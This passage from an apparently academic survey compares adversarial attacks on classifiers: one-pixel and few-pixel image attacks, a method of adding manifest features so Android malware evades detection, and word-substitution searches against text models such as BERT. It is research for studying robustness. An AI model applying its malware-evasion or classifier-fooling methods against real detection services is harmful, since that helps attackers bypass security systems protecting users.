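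Results for the logit version conflict. Carlini and Wagner report that it fails too, and attribute the failure to the unweighted sum of the other labels, whose flaws grow with the size of the logits. Wiyatno and Xu report that it succeeded on every MNIST image, changing 37 pixels on average. They counted the easiest target label for each image, which may explain part of the difference. Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded every time, changing 19 pixels on average for random targets.

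### Adding features to malware

Many inputs to security systems are either present or absent, unlike pixels, which have intermediate intensities. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to such inputs in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app is described by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera, and an average malicious app has 62 of these features.

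The altered app must still work, including its malicious part. This requirement replaces the readability constraint, since nobody reads the features. Grosse and colleagues meet it by only adding features, since removing one could break the app, and by adding them only to the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it needs. Each addition takes one extra line and doesn't change the program code. In terms of candidate sets, an absent manifest feature has exactly one replacement, and a feature that is already present has none.

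The attack computes the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to every feature, adds the permitted feature with the largest positive derivative, and repeats. It stops when the label flips, when it has added 20 features, or when no derivative is positive. It can add features one at a time instead of in pairs because there are only two labels, whose probabilities add up to one. The limit of 20 keeps an average malicious app within the normal range of feature counts, since a quarter of malicious apps have 83 features or more.

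Grosse and colleagues tested 35 networks. The attack disguised between 35% and 84% of the malware that the networks had detected, although the text of the paper gives the minimum as 50%. For the design they considered the best compromise, with two layers of 200 neurons, the range was 63% to 78%. Training the classifier on manifest features alone made it weaker, with up to 99% of the malware evading detection, probably because the attacker could then influence every kind of feature the classifier used.

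When a feature can only jump from 0 to 1, the gradient may change along the way, so its starting value may not predict the effect of the jump. JSMA has the same difficulty with images because it sets each chosen pixel straight to its maximum. Attacks that change pixels in very small steps may be less affected.

### How well gradients predict a full change

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. Suppose that brightening a black pixel to intensity $v$ changes the target's logit by $0.4v - 0.6v^2$. The derivative at $v = 0$ is 0.4, so the attack's estimate is that setting the pixel to 1 raises the logit by 0.4, but it actually lowers the logit by 0.2. JSMA would still keep this change, because after each step it checks only whether the classifier outputs the target label.

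*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit of $\lambda C / 2$ on this error, where $C$ is the number of colour values per pixel and $\lambda$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the pixel changes. In the example, $C$ is 1 and the slope falls from 0.4 to −0.8, so $\lambda$ is 1.2 and the limit is 0.6, which equals the error.

The paper also measures how well gradients predict the effect of changing one more pixel, partway through a search, on the margin between the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one. On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public collection of robust models, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet classifiers, it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the size of the predicted effect was almost useless there.

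Gradients were more reliable for some other choices. A pixel with three colours has eight extreme values, and following the sign of the gradient for each colour picked the best of the eight 26% to 36% of the time on the nine CIFAR-10 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Gradients were also much better at ranking changed pixels by how much the attack would lose if it restored them. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for changing new ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses gradients to choose which pixels to restore, while JSMA uses them to choose which new pixels to change. This may help explain why JSMA needs to change more pixels, although the measurements come from different networks.

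Most attacks that followed JSMA still rely on gradients, but they can revise the set of changed pixels as they go. PGD₀, for example, adjusts the whole image using gradients and then keeps only the permitted number of changes. *SegPAR* (2026) describes PGD₀ as prone to getting stuck on solutions that no small adjustment improves. A later attack, sparse-PGD, chooses pixels and colours separately. It gives each pixel a continuous score used to decide whether to change it, adjusts the scores and colours with gradients, and chooses a new set of pixels when progress stalls.

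Sparse-PGD keeps every change it makes, even those that don't help. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sparse-PGD left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified on two classifiers trained to resist it, while a random search that ignores gradients left 35% to 61%. The current standard test for few-pixel attacks, sparse-AutoAttack, therefore runs two versions of sparse-PGD and the random search, and counts an image as misclassified if any of the three succeeds.

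The paper's own attack, GRS, uses gradients to suggest which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, then runs the classifier on each suggestion and keeps only those that improve the result. In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was stronger than the three attacks combined or within one percentage point of them, while using less than half their maximum computation. When the researchers made GRS accept every suggestion, the share of images still classified correctly rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

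## Choosing pixels by querying the classifier

JSMA needs the classifier's parameters to compute gradients. But an attacker who can only submit images can change a pixel, run the classifier again, and compare the outputs. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes two attacks that work this way. One tries pixels at random, while the other uses each round of queries to decide which pixels to try next.

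### Trying pixels at random

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. Networks commonly receive images rescaled so that colour values fall on both sides of zero. To test a pixel, the attack replaces each of its colour values with $p$ or $-p$, keeping the original sign, so $p$ sets the strength of the change. The attacker only needs to see the network's predicted label to tell whether the pixel is critical.

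For each of four datasets, the researchers drew 1,000 test images and discarded the ones that the network already got wrong. They ran half as many trials on each image as it had pixels, or 512 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. At strength 100, almost 80% of the CIFAR-10 pixels they tried were critical.

However, 100 is far outside the valid range for these images, so the result shows how much one impossible value can affect the network's output, not how easily someone could alter a real photograph to fool it. Weaker changes sometimes worked too. At strength 1, changing a single pixel made the network label an automobile as a "truck" and a cat as a "dog".

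Critical pixels were less common in MNIST digits, probably because most of their pixels are background. They were also less common in STL10 photographs, which are larger, so each pixel matters less. For ImageNet, the attack therefore changed 50 random pixels at a time, about 0.1% of the image, and tried up to 5,000 sets.

### The local search

The second attack keeps the final image within the valid range and chooses its pixels more carefully. It also needs more information, because it uses the probability of the right label. Let $f_c(x)$ be that probability for the current image, and $x^{(u)}$ the same image with only pixel $u$ changed to strength $p$. The useful pixels are those with a large drop

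$$D_u = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(u)})$$

The search works in rounds:

1. It picks 10% of the pixel locations at random, which is about 102 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet.
2. It tests each location on a separate copy of the image and records the drop.
3. It selects the $t$ pixels with the largest drops and alters them in the image itself.
4. If the label has changed, it stops. Otherwise, it takes the pixels in a small square around each altered pixel as the next locations to test, and returns to step 2.

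The search runs for at most $R$ rounds. In the experiments, $t$ was 5 and $R$ was 150, so the attack could alter at most 750 pixels. The squares were about 10 pixels wide, so by the paper's count each round after the first took at most 500 queries. An altered pixel could not be altered again for the next 30 rounds.

In both the prose and the pseudocode of the published description, step 3 sorts the copies by the right label's probability, from highest to lowest, and keeps the first $t$. This selects the pixels with the smallest drops in that probability. But the paper also explains that pixels with a larger drop are more likely to be useful, so the sorting order is probably a mistake.

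The search also tests a different change from the one it makes. It tests a pixel at strength $p$, which it raises or lowers during the search and which may be outside the valid range. It then multiplies the chosen pixels' colour values by 1.5, and any result outside the range wraps around to the other end. With a range of −2 to 2, for example, 0.1 becomes only 0.15, 1.0 becomes 1.5, and 1.6 becomes 2.4, which wraps around to −1.6.

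The drop measured when testing a pixel therefore may not predict the effect of altering it in the attack, just as deleting a word may not predict the effect of replacing it with a synonym. The tests also assume that the classifier accepts invalid values, but an online service that takes ordinary image files would not receive those values unchanged.

### How often the local search succeeded

The paper reports the share of all test images that the network misclassified before and after the attack. Leaving out the images it got wrong from the start gives the attack success rate:

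$$\frac{\text{error after} - \text{error before}}{100\% - \text{error before}}$$

The table shows this formula applied to Network-in-Network, a convolutional design. These versions were trained with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Error before | Error after | Attack success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
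| CIFAR-10 | 11.65% | 97.63% | 97.3% | 3.75% |
| SVHN | 9.71% | 97.06% | 96.7% | 4.51% |
| MNIST | 0.33% | 91.42% | 91.4% | 2.24% |
| STL10 | 29.81% | 58.17% | 40.4% | 1.20% |

On ImageNet, the attack changed roughly 0.5% of the pixels on average, or about 200 to 280 of the 50,176 in each image. The four networks misclassified between 72% and 94% of the altered images. The 72% was for a 19-layer network that had already misclassified 46.4% of the original images, so the attack succeeded on about 48% of the images that network had classified correctly.

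Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan conclude that their attack is more effective than the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the gradient. This holds for most, but not all, of their networks. On the 19-layer ImageNet network, the gradient method succeeded on 72% of correctly classified images. On STL10, for Network-in-Network without batch normalization, it succeeded on 80%, compared with 27% for the local search.

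For another design, VGG with batch normalization, the paper reports that the gradient method didn't flip any image's label in the four smaller datasets. Noticeable changes to every pixel would normally flip at least a few labels, so the setup may have been faulty.

The researchers also tried to push the correct label out of the network's top four guesses, since many image systems output several. The attack changed 7.27% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, and the share of images with the correct label missing from the top four rose from 1.84% to 60%. Between 25% and 43% of the images altered for one CIFAR-10 network also fooled modified versions of it, so an attacker might be able to query a similar network instead of the target.

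### Where the chosen pixels lie

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used saliency maps to check whether the search tends to choose the pixels with the largest gradients. These maps rank each pixel by the largest absolute gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to its three colour values. On ImageNet, the top 10% of pixels in the saliency map included over 23% of the pixels that the search altered, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

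The significance test treats about 200 altered pixels as independent draws, but the search looks near pixels it has already altered, so its choices cluster and the test overstates the certainty. The overlap is also modest, since more than three quarters of the altered pixels were outside the top 10% by saliency. This may be partly because the saliency map describes the original image, while the search makes large changes to an image it has already altered.

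Orsini and colleagues later described this attack and CornerSearch, a 2019 attack, as narrowing the search to image areas with sensitive contents. This is misleading, because the local search starts from random locations and has to find influential pixels by querying. Its only assumption about images is that the neighbours of an influential pixel are worth testing. This assumption limits where the attack can be used, since the columns of a network log, for example, have no comparable neighbours. CornerSearch doesn't need the assumption, because it tests every pixel.

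### Changing a single pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) reduced the number of pixels changed to one but allowed that pixel any valid colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 16.7 million colours, which gives about 17 billion possible changes.

They search this space with differential evolution, an algorithm that improves a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation, it creates a new candidate from three existing ones:

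$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{r_1} + 0.5\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

If the three candidates are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the new candidate is in column 13. The paper prints a plus sign inside the bracket where the standard formula has a minus. The plus would give column 27 and tend to push candidates off the image. The attack then runs the classifier on the new candidate and keeps it if it does better than the old candidate with the same index. The attack stops after at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

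The table shows the success rates for non-targeted attacks. The Kaggle images are a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise modified pictures.

| Network | Kaggle images, random pixel | Kaggle images, one-pixel attack | Original images, one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 49.70% | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network-in-Network | 41.72% | 72.85% | 35.20% |
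| VGG16 | 15.57% | 63.53% | 31.40% |

Only the last column is an attack success rate in the usual sense. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues included pictures that the network had misclassified and treated the network's label as correct. Networks are probably less confident about those pictures, so their labels are easier to change. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) repeated the attack with the same search settings but counted only correctly classified images.

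Changing one pixel was enough to cause a misclassification for at most about a third of the images in the original test set, and for 16% of the images in a test on 150 ImageNet photographs. The paper suggests, however, that one pixel is enough for most natural images.

The comparison with random changes is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the random search as 100 attempts per image but also states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If 100 is correct, random changes flipped half of the Kaggle images on one network with far fewer queries than the one-pixel attack's differential evolution, which averaged 12,400 to 20,000 queries per altered image on the three networks.

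Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan measured how often changing a single pixel caused a misclassification on four datasets, although many of their changes used invalid colours. Despite these measurements, Su and colleagues write that the earlier paper used one-pixel changes only as a starting point and didn't measure their effect systematically.

### Testing every pixel at its extreme colours

An attack can test every possible one-pixel change if it limits each of the three colour values to 0 or 1. This gives eight colours per pixel and 8,192 changes for a CIFAR-10 image, which is fewer queries than the one-pixel attack used on average. However, the search misses any pixel that works only at an intermediate colour.

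CornerSearch, from Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), begins with this exhaustive test. The attack stops if a single change causes a misclassification. Otherwise, for each wrong label, it ranks all 8,192 changes by the gap between that label's logit and the right label's. It also ranks them once using whichever wrong label scores highest.

CornerSearch then combines changes from the top $N$ in each ranking. It draws them at random, with the change in place $i$ having probability

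$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

With $N = 100$, the first change has a probability of 1.99% per draw and the last has 0.01%. The attack tests 1,000 combinations from each ranking, first with two changes, then three, and so on up to 50. Each combination starts from the original image, so a poor early choice doesn't affect later ones, and the classifier can process many combinations at once.

The attack requires many queries, about 498,000 for a CIFAR-10 run that never succeeds. It can also miss pixels that have little effect alone but a large effect together, because those pixels never reach the top 100.

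Croce and Hein compared attacks on Network-in-Network. They took the local search's figures from the original paper because that paper's code and networks weren't available, and ran the other attacks on a retrained network. The Pointwise Attack starts from an altered image that already fools the classifier and reduces the number of changed pixels.

| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Average pixels, CIFAR-10 | Success, MNIST | Average pixels, MNIST |
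|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 97.32% | 38.4 | 91.39% | 17.6 |
| Pointwise Attack | 100% | 4.6 | 92.35% | 8.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 16.6 | 87.9% | 46.0 |
| CornerSearch | 99.56% | 2.8 | 97.38% | 9.2 |

CornerSearch changed about one-fourteenth as many CIFAR-10 pixels as the local search and far fewer than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Half of its successful CIFAR-10 attacks changed at most two pixels. On larger ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 93% of 89 images, changing 50 pixels or fewer in half of those. SparseFool, a white-box attack, succeeded on all 89 and ran about 55 times faster, but changed a median of 101 pixels.

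The two papers report different results from training a network on altered images. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found that this improved resistance to a new local search by only 1% to 2%. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by PGD₀, their gradient attack, and then let CornerSearch change up to 10 pixels. The network still classified 46.0% of the images correctly, compared with 2.2% for an ordinarily trained one. The local search could change up to 750 pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

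### Hiding the changes

A changed pixel can have a valid colour and still be easy to see. The one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 changed each of the pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 145 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough to put a bright dot in a dark area. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes an attack that changes five pixels but includes the size of the changes in the score that the search optimizes. This reduced the average change to about 19 per colour value.

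Croce and Hein set a separate limit for every pixel, based on how much the image varies around it. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and do the same with the neighbours above and below. The limit depends on $\sigma$, the square root of the smaller of the two results. The altered value is

$$y = (1 + \lambda\sigma)\,x, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda \le \kappa$$

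where $x$ is the original value and $\kappa$ sets the overall strength.

Suppose a colour value is 0.50, its horizontal neighbours are 0.40 and 0.60, and its vertical neighbours are 0.45 and 0.55. The standard deviations are 0.082 horizontally and 0.041 vertically, and $\sigma$ is the square root of the smaller one, $\sqrt{0.041}$, or about 0.20. With $\kappa = 0.4$, the setting used for CIFAR-10, the colour value can change by at most 0.04. If the vertical neighbours were also 0.50, $\sigma$ would be zero and the value couldn't change at all.

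The rule therefore blocks changes in flat areas such as a clear sky, and along perfectly straight horizontal or vertical edges, where a changed pixel would stand out. All three colour values of a pixel share the same $\lambda$, so the pixel mostly becomes lighter or darker instead of changing colour.

This rule makes the attack much weaker. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch with 10 unrestricted pixels left 2.2% of images correctly classified. With the rule, it left 52.4%, even though it could change up to 100 pixels. A gradient attack under the same rule left 27.6%, so CornerSearch's weaker result was partly due to its search. Croce and Hein call the changes imperceivable, but they support this with enlarged examples, not ratings from viewers.

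### GreedyPixel and differing pixel budgets

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) returns to changing one pixel at a time. The attacker ranks the pixels using the gradients of a surrogate, a different model whose parameters are available. For each pixel in that order, the attacker tests all eight ways of raising or lowering its three colour values by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ on the target classifier, and keeps the best one if it improves the confidence gap. The attack stops as soon as the label changes.

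The main tests limited the attack to 20,000 queries, enough for 2,500 pixel updates. That is enough to update every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image more than twice, but only about 5% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph. The tests set $\epsilon$ to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale in one setting and left it unlimited in another. Neither setting had a separate limit on the number of pixels changed.

*GreedyPixel* compares the unlimited setting with BruSLe, a black-box attack from 2024 that changed a fixed number of pixels. The budgets of these attacks differ considerably:

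| Attack | Most pixels it may change | Limit on each pixel | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | 750 | Valid range | None stated, but 150 rounds |
| One-pixel attack | 1 | Valid range | About 40,000 |
| CornerSearch, CIFAR-10 | 50 | Extreme colours only | About 498,000 |
| BruSLe | 10 on CIFAR-10, 50 on ImageNet | Valid range | 20,000 |
| GreedyPixel | No separate limit | 4 out of 255, or valid range | 20,000 |

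In the unlimited setting, GreedyPixel succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and BruSLe on 98.7%. But BruSLe could change only 10 pixels, while GreedyPixel tested about 40 on average (318 queries at eight per pixel). GreedyPixel rejects some changes, so it changed at most about 40 pixels on average, but the comparison doesn't show which attack would succeed more often with the same number of pixels. With the limit of 4 out of 255, GreedyPixel also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, but it tested about 250 pixels on average, a quarter of the image.

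On ImageNet, the same limit of 20,000 queries reduced its success rate against the ResNet-50 network to 60.0%. The surrogate contributed little to this, since taking the pixels in random order still gave 54.9%. Ranking them by the target's own gradients gave 86.1%. Raising the limit to 400,000 queries brought success to 99.9%, so most of the failures at 20,000 happened because the search ran out of queries.

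Wang, Chang and colleagues also claim that after one pass over the image, no further change to a single pixel can improve the result, but the method doesn't guarantee this. A change that didn't help when the attack tested it may help after later pixels change. The claim holds only after a full pass in which the attack accepts no changes.

The paper includes a user study in which 30 people looked for differences between original and altered images. When changes were limited to 4 out of 255, they judged them invisible in 47 of 50 CIFAR-10 images and 49 of 50 ImageNet images. Without the limit, the numbers fell to 4 and 20 for GreedyPixel, and to 0 and 2 for BruSLe. So changing few pixels did not keep the alterations hidden when each pixel could take any colour.

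GreedyPixel also lowered the confidence of the correct label on two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition, using at most 400 queries and 50 pixels per image. The paper gives examples but no success rate. GRS, the 2026 attack described in the previous section, couldn't attack these services directly because it needs the target's gradients.

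## Why a heuristic search can fail within its budget

An attack fails on an input either because no permitted change within the budget flips the label, or because the search doesn't find one that does. The attacker sees the same result in both cases. Nearly all of GreedyPixel's failures on ImageNet photographs were of the second kind, since a higher query limit removed them.

The early papers acknowledge that their attacks can fail. Samanta and Mehta write that a text, unlike an image, can't always be converted into an adversarial version, because the changes must keep it meaningful. That would mean no permitted change could have fooled the classifier. But their attack is a greedy search that ranks the words only once, so it may sometimes miss an adversarial version that exists, and they didn't check whether it did.

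Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe local search as "incomplete", and their pseudocode returns "Failure" if the label hasn't changed after the last round. They give the same warning about their random search, which draws pixels with replacement and so can test some twice and others never. If a CIFAR-10 photograph has exactly one critical pixel, 512 draws from 1,024 pixels miss it with probability $(1 - 1/1024)^{512}$, or about 61%. They consider brute-force search generally infeasible, especially for large images.

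### What NP-hardness means here

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu et al., 2019) proves that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general. This means that a fast method for solving every case, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

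The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 14, and the target is 17. Imagine a four-word text in which each word's embedding is one of these numbers, and each word has one replacement, whose embedding is zero. Let the classifier's score for the wrong label be

$$-(\text{sum of the embeddings} - 17)^2$$

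The highest possible score is zero, which the attacker reaches by replacing the words for 5 and 8, since 3 + 14 = 17. A method that always found the best replacements would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, probably by mistake, because the text describes the aim as getting as close to the target as possible.)

Greedy search fails on this text because its first word replacement lowers the sum by 14, from 30 to 16, and every later replacement moves the sum further from 17.

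NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every classifier and every text, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. It doesn't show how often heuristic search fails on real texts and classifiers, and many individual cases may be easy. For a spam filter that adds up word weights, for example, sorting is enough. Bao and colleagues are describing the worst case when they write that heuristic search can bring "arbitrarily bad attack results".

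In the proof, the attacker can also replace any number of words. With a fixed budget of four replacements, the number of possible texts grows roughly as the fourth power of the text's length, so trying them all takes polynomial time. NP-hardness therefore doesn't explain why trying all 40.6 billion versions of a 200-word review is impractical.

### Too few replacement words

A search can't succeed if the candidate sets contain nothing useful. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted the replacements that a strict word-similarity rule leaves. They used counter-fitted embeddings covering 65,713 words. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, a word has 0.72 permitted neighbours on average. The average is 2.63 among words that have any, so about 73% of the vocabulary has none. The attacks they tested also checked parts of speech and sentence similarity,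 which leaves even fewer candidates.

These averages weight every word in the vocabulary equally, so the words in a review may have more or fewer neighbours. Still, in a 20-word sentence where only five words have candidates, an attack with a budget of four has few choices.

If the attacker allows only the listed candidates and none of them can flip the label, the search hasn't missed a successful change. But a person might still find a natural rewording that flips the label, and a larger candidate set might include it. If the attacker would allow that rewording, the failure counts as a miss.

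### Gradients and distant synonyms

Wang and colleagues argue in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* that image attacks adapted to text can't guarantee success, because synonyms can have distant embeddings and a gradient is reliable only near the original embedding. Some of these attacks choose the word whose embedding lies in the direction of the gradient. Others alter the embeddings freely, as if they were pixels, and then replace each altered embedding with the nearest real word.

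An attack that searches only neighbouring embeddings may miss the synonym that would have worked, and one that relies on the gradient may wrongly estimate the effect of changing a whole word.

Lei and colleagues express this reliance on the gradient as a formula. Let $v$ be the embeddings of the original text, $v'$ those of the altered text, and $C$ the classifier's score for the wrong label. Gradient attacks rely on the approximation

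$$C(v') \approx C(v) + \nabla C(v) \cdot (v' - v)$$

If the gradient's linear approximation were exact, each swap would add a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other swaps, and sorting the swaps by that amount would find the best set, as it does for a linear spam filter. When swaps interact, a gradient attack can find the best set under the approximation and still fail to fool the classifier.

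For a smooth classifier, the possible error grows with the square of the distance. In the earlier example with two-coordinate embeddings, "dull" and "boring" were 1.36 apart, so the possible error is about 20 times as large as for a step of 0.3. Many networks also use functions whose slope changes abruptly, so they aren't smooth.

Lei and colleagues also compared search methods against a convolutional network, giving each method the same candidate sets. When attacks could change 20% of the words, a gradient method by Gong and colleagues succeeded on 9.1% of Yelp reviews, while a greedy search that ran the classifier on each replacement succeeded on 45.0%. For emails, the figures were 3.4% and 24.9%.

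Wang and colleagues criticize text attacks in general, but their criticism applies mainly to attacks that use gradients to predict the effect of a swap. PWWS and TextFooler measure the effect directly by running the classifier on each replacement. They are not guaranteed to succeed either, but for other reasons.

### Changes that work only together

Suppose the classifier's confidence in the right label is 0.50 higher than in the highest-scoring wrong label, so the confidence gap is −0.50. The attacker may make two of three possible changes, *a*, *b* and *c*.

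| Changes made | Added to the gap | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| *b* alone, or *c* alone | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| *a* with *b*, or *a* with *c* | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| *b* with *c* | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.65 | +0.15 |

Greedy search takes *a* first because it adds the most. Adding *b* or *c* then brings the total to 0.35, which isn't enough. The attack fails after using its budget of two changes, even though *b* and *c* together would have flipped the label. With a budget of three, greedy search would succeed, but it would use three changes when two are enough.

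A heuristic search can fail within its budget when a text contains the same evidence twice. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough to keep the label "favourable". Replacing one of them barely affects the classifier, but replacing both flips the label. Ranking words by the effect of deleting each one doesn't help, because both words rank low when deleting either alone has little effect.

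Ranking the changes only once, on the original text, causes a related problem. The effect of *c* rises from 0.05 to 0.55 once the attacker has made change *b*, but the ranking still puts *c* near the bottom. A full greedy search retests after each step, so it would measure the 0.55, but only if it had chosen *b* first.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions instead of one. With a width of two, it would keep *a* and either *b* or *c* after the first step, extend both, and find the pair *b* and *c*. This tests every pair in this small example, but in a real text the search can still miss a promising pair if both changes look weak on their own.

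Greedy search can do much worse than this. If *a* added only 0.06 alone and 0.11 together with *b* or *c*, greedy search would still take *a* first and end at 0.11 instead of 0.60. Wang and colleagues warn that greedy search can perform arbitrarily poorly when the classifier departs even slightly from submodularity, the property that each change adds less the more changes the attacker has already made. This example violates submodularity because *c* adds more after *b*. Some later methods also rely on submodularity for their performance bounds.

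Lei and colleagues designed a search that considers word changes jointly. In each round, it picks the five words with the largest gradients and tests every combination of their replacements. With three candidates per word, this gives 1,024 texts per round, including the unchanged one. When at most 20% of the words could be changed, switching from greedy search to this method raised the success rate from 45.0% to 55.9% on Yelp reviews, from 24.9% to 45.3% on emails, and from 28.4% to 45.4% on news articles.

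But the network in these tests switched off a random 5% of its units each time it ran, so its output varied slightly for the same text. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement, while the effect of five at once is clearer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from overcoming the noise rather than from finding replacements that work only in combination.

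### Running out of queries

More thorough searches also need more queries. For a 20-word sentence with 5 synonyms per word and up to 4 changes, the most queries each method could need are:

| Search | Queries |
|---|---|
| Fixed order, ranked by deletion | 41 |
| Full greedy | 371 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 2,261 |
| Every permitted text | 3,175,476 |

A limit of 200 queries would stop the full greedy search after two changes. If the label flips only after a third change, the attack fails because of the query limit, with half the attack budget unused.

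Yoo and colleagues measured success at different query limits, up to 20,000 per text for Yelp reviews and 3,000 for short film reviews and sentence pairs. On both kinds of review, fixed-order searches succeeded more often at low limits, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. At the very lowest limits, a random order did better than ranking words by deletion, because it uses no queries for ranking. On the sentence pairs, which are short, ranking didn't improve results enough to justify the queries it used.

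An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a limited search can fail even when a single change would succeed. They added or removed diagnosis codes in medical records to attack a network that predicts heart disease. Each record has space for 4,130 codes at each of 200 visits, so there are 826,000 possible single changes. A full greedy search, with an hour per record, succeeded on every record by changing one code. A version that considered only two random candidates at each step, with a limit of 60 seconds, succeeded on 10% of records. Considering ten candidates raised this to 25%.

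So for about 90% of the records, changing one code would have been enough, but the two-candidate search found no solution in time. Using gradients to choose the two candidates raised success to 98% within the same 60 seconds. But this search changed 2.06 codes on average, so if it had been limited to one change, it would have failed on some records where one was enough.

### Comparing search methods on equal terms

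A new attack often combines a new search method with a new candidate set, so either may explain a higher success rate. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the candidates and constraints fixed. They tested other kinds of search besides the fixed orders described earlier, using 15 combinations of network, dataset and word list. The networks were BERT and the LSTM, an older kind of network.

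Two of the methods, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization, keep a population of 60 altered texts. Particle swarm optimization, which Zang and colleagues had used with sememes, moves each text towards its own best earlier version and the best version in the population. The table shows results for BERT with WordNet synonyms. Query counts are averages over successful attacks, so they exclude queries made in failed attacks.

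| Search | Success, Yelp | Queries, Yelp | Success, short film reviews | Queries, short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

All the methods searched the same texts, so the differences in their success rates give a minimum number of misses. Particle swarm succeeded on 74.9% of the Yelp reviews and the fixed-order search on 54.3%, which means the fixed-order search missed a successful version for at least 20.6% of the reviews. Particle swarm failed on the other 25.1%, either because it missed a successful version or because none existed, and only an exhaustive check could determine which.

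The sentence-similarity rule effectively limited how many words these attacks could change, although they had no explicit limit. Each swap tends to make the text less similar to the original, so an early swap that achieves little can rule out a better one later. The attacks also couldn't change the same word twice.

Across all 15 experiments, particle swarm used over six times as many queries as beam search, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 experiments and beat its success rate in only one. This suggests that beam search alone provides much of the benefit of keeping several partial solutions.

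Berger and colleagues added much simpler methods to the comparison. One goes through the words in random order, tries a single random replacement for each, and keeps it if the classifier's output moves toward a different label. Another always tries the permitted word farthest from the original in embedding space. A third keeps sampling random replacements until the label flips or it reaches a limit, and may change the same word more than once.

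The tests of these methods used three levels of strictness. The strict rules require a similarity of at least 0.9 for both words and sentences, and the relaxed rules require at least 0.7. Both also require the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. With no rules, an attack can replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours. The results below are for BERT on short film reviews.

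| Search | Success, strict | Success, relaxed | Queries, relaxed | Success, no rules | Words changed, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 90.2% | 933 | 100% | 8.9% |
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 84.6% | 209 | 100% | 9.2% |
| Fixed order, by deletion | 17.0% | 78.8% | 68 | 99.8% | 16.4% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% | 63.9% | 18 | 98.7% | 37.5% |
| Farthest word, one pass | 12.3% | 36.1% | 8 | 78.3% | 27.1% |
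| Random word, one pass | 11.5% | 33.6% | 9 | 68.3% | 50.6% |

Under the strict constraints, repeated random sampling did as well as ranking by deletion. So few replacements were allowed that Berger and colleagues' optimization method, which samples replacements at random, had the same success rate in all three runs. With no constraints, nearly every search succeeded. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's classifiers are too easy to fool and its constraints too strict for useful research on search methods.

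In the relaxed results, reported in the paper's appendix, beam search succeeded on 90.2% of reviews, compared with 63.9% for repeated random sampling. The choice of search therefore matters most when there are enough candidates for some combinations to be much better than others, but not so many that almost any combination works.

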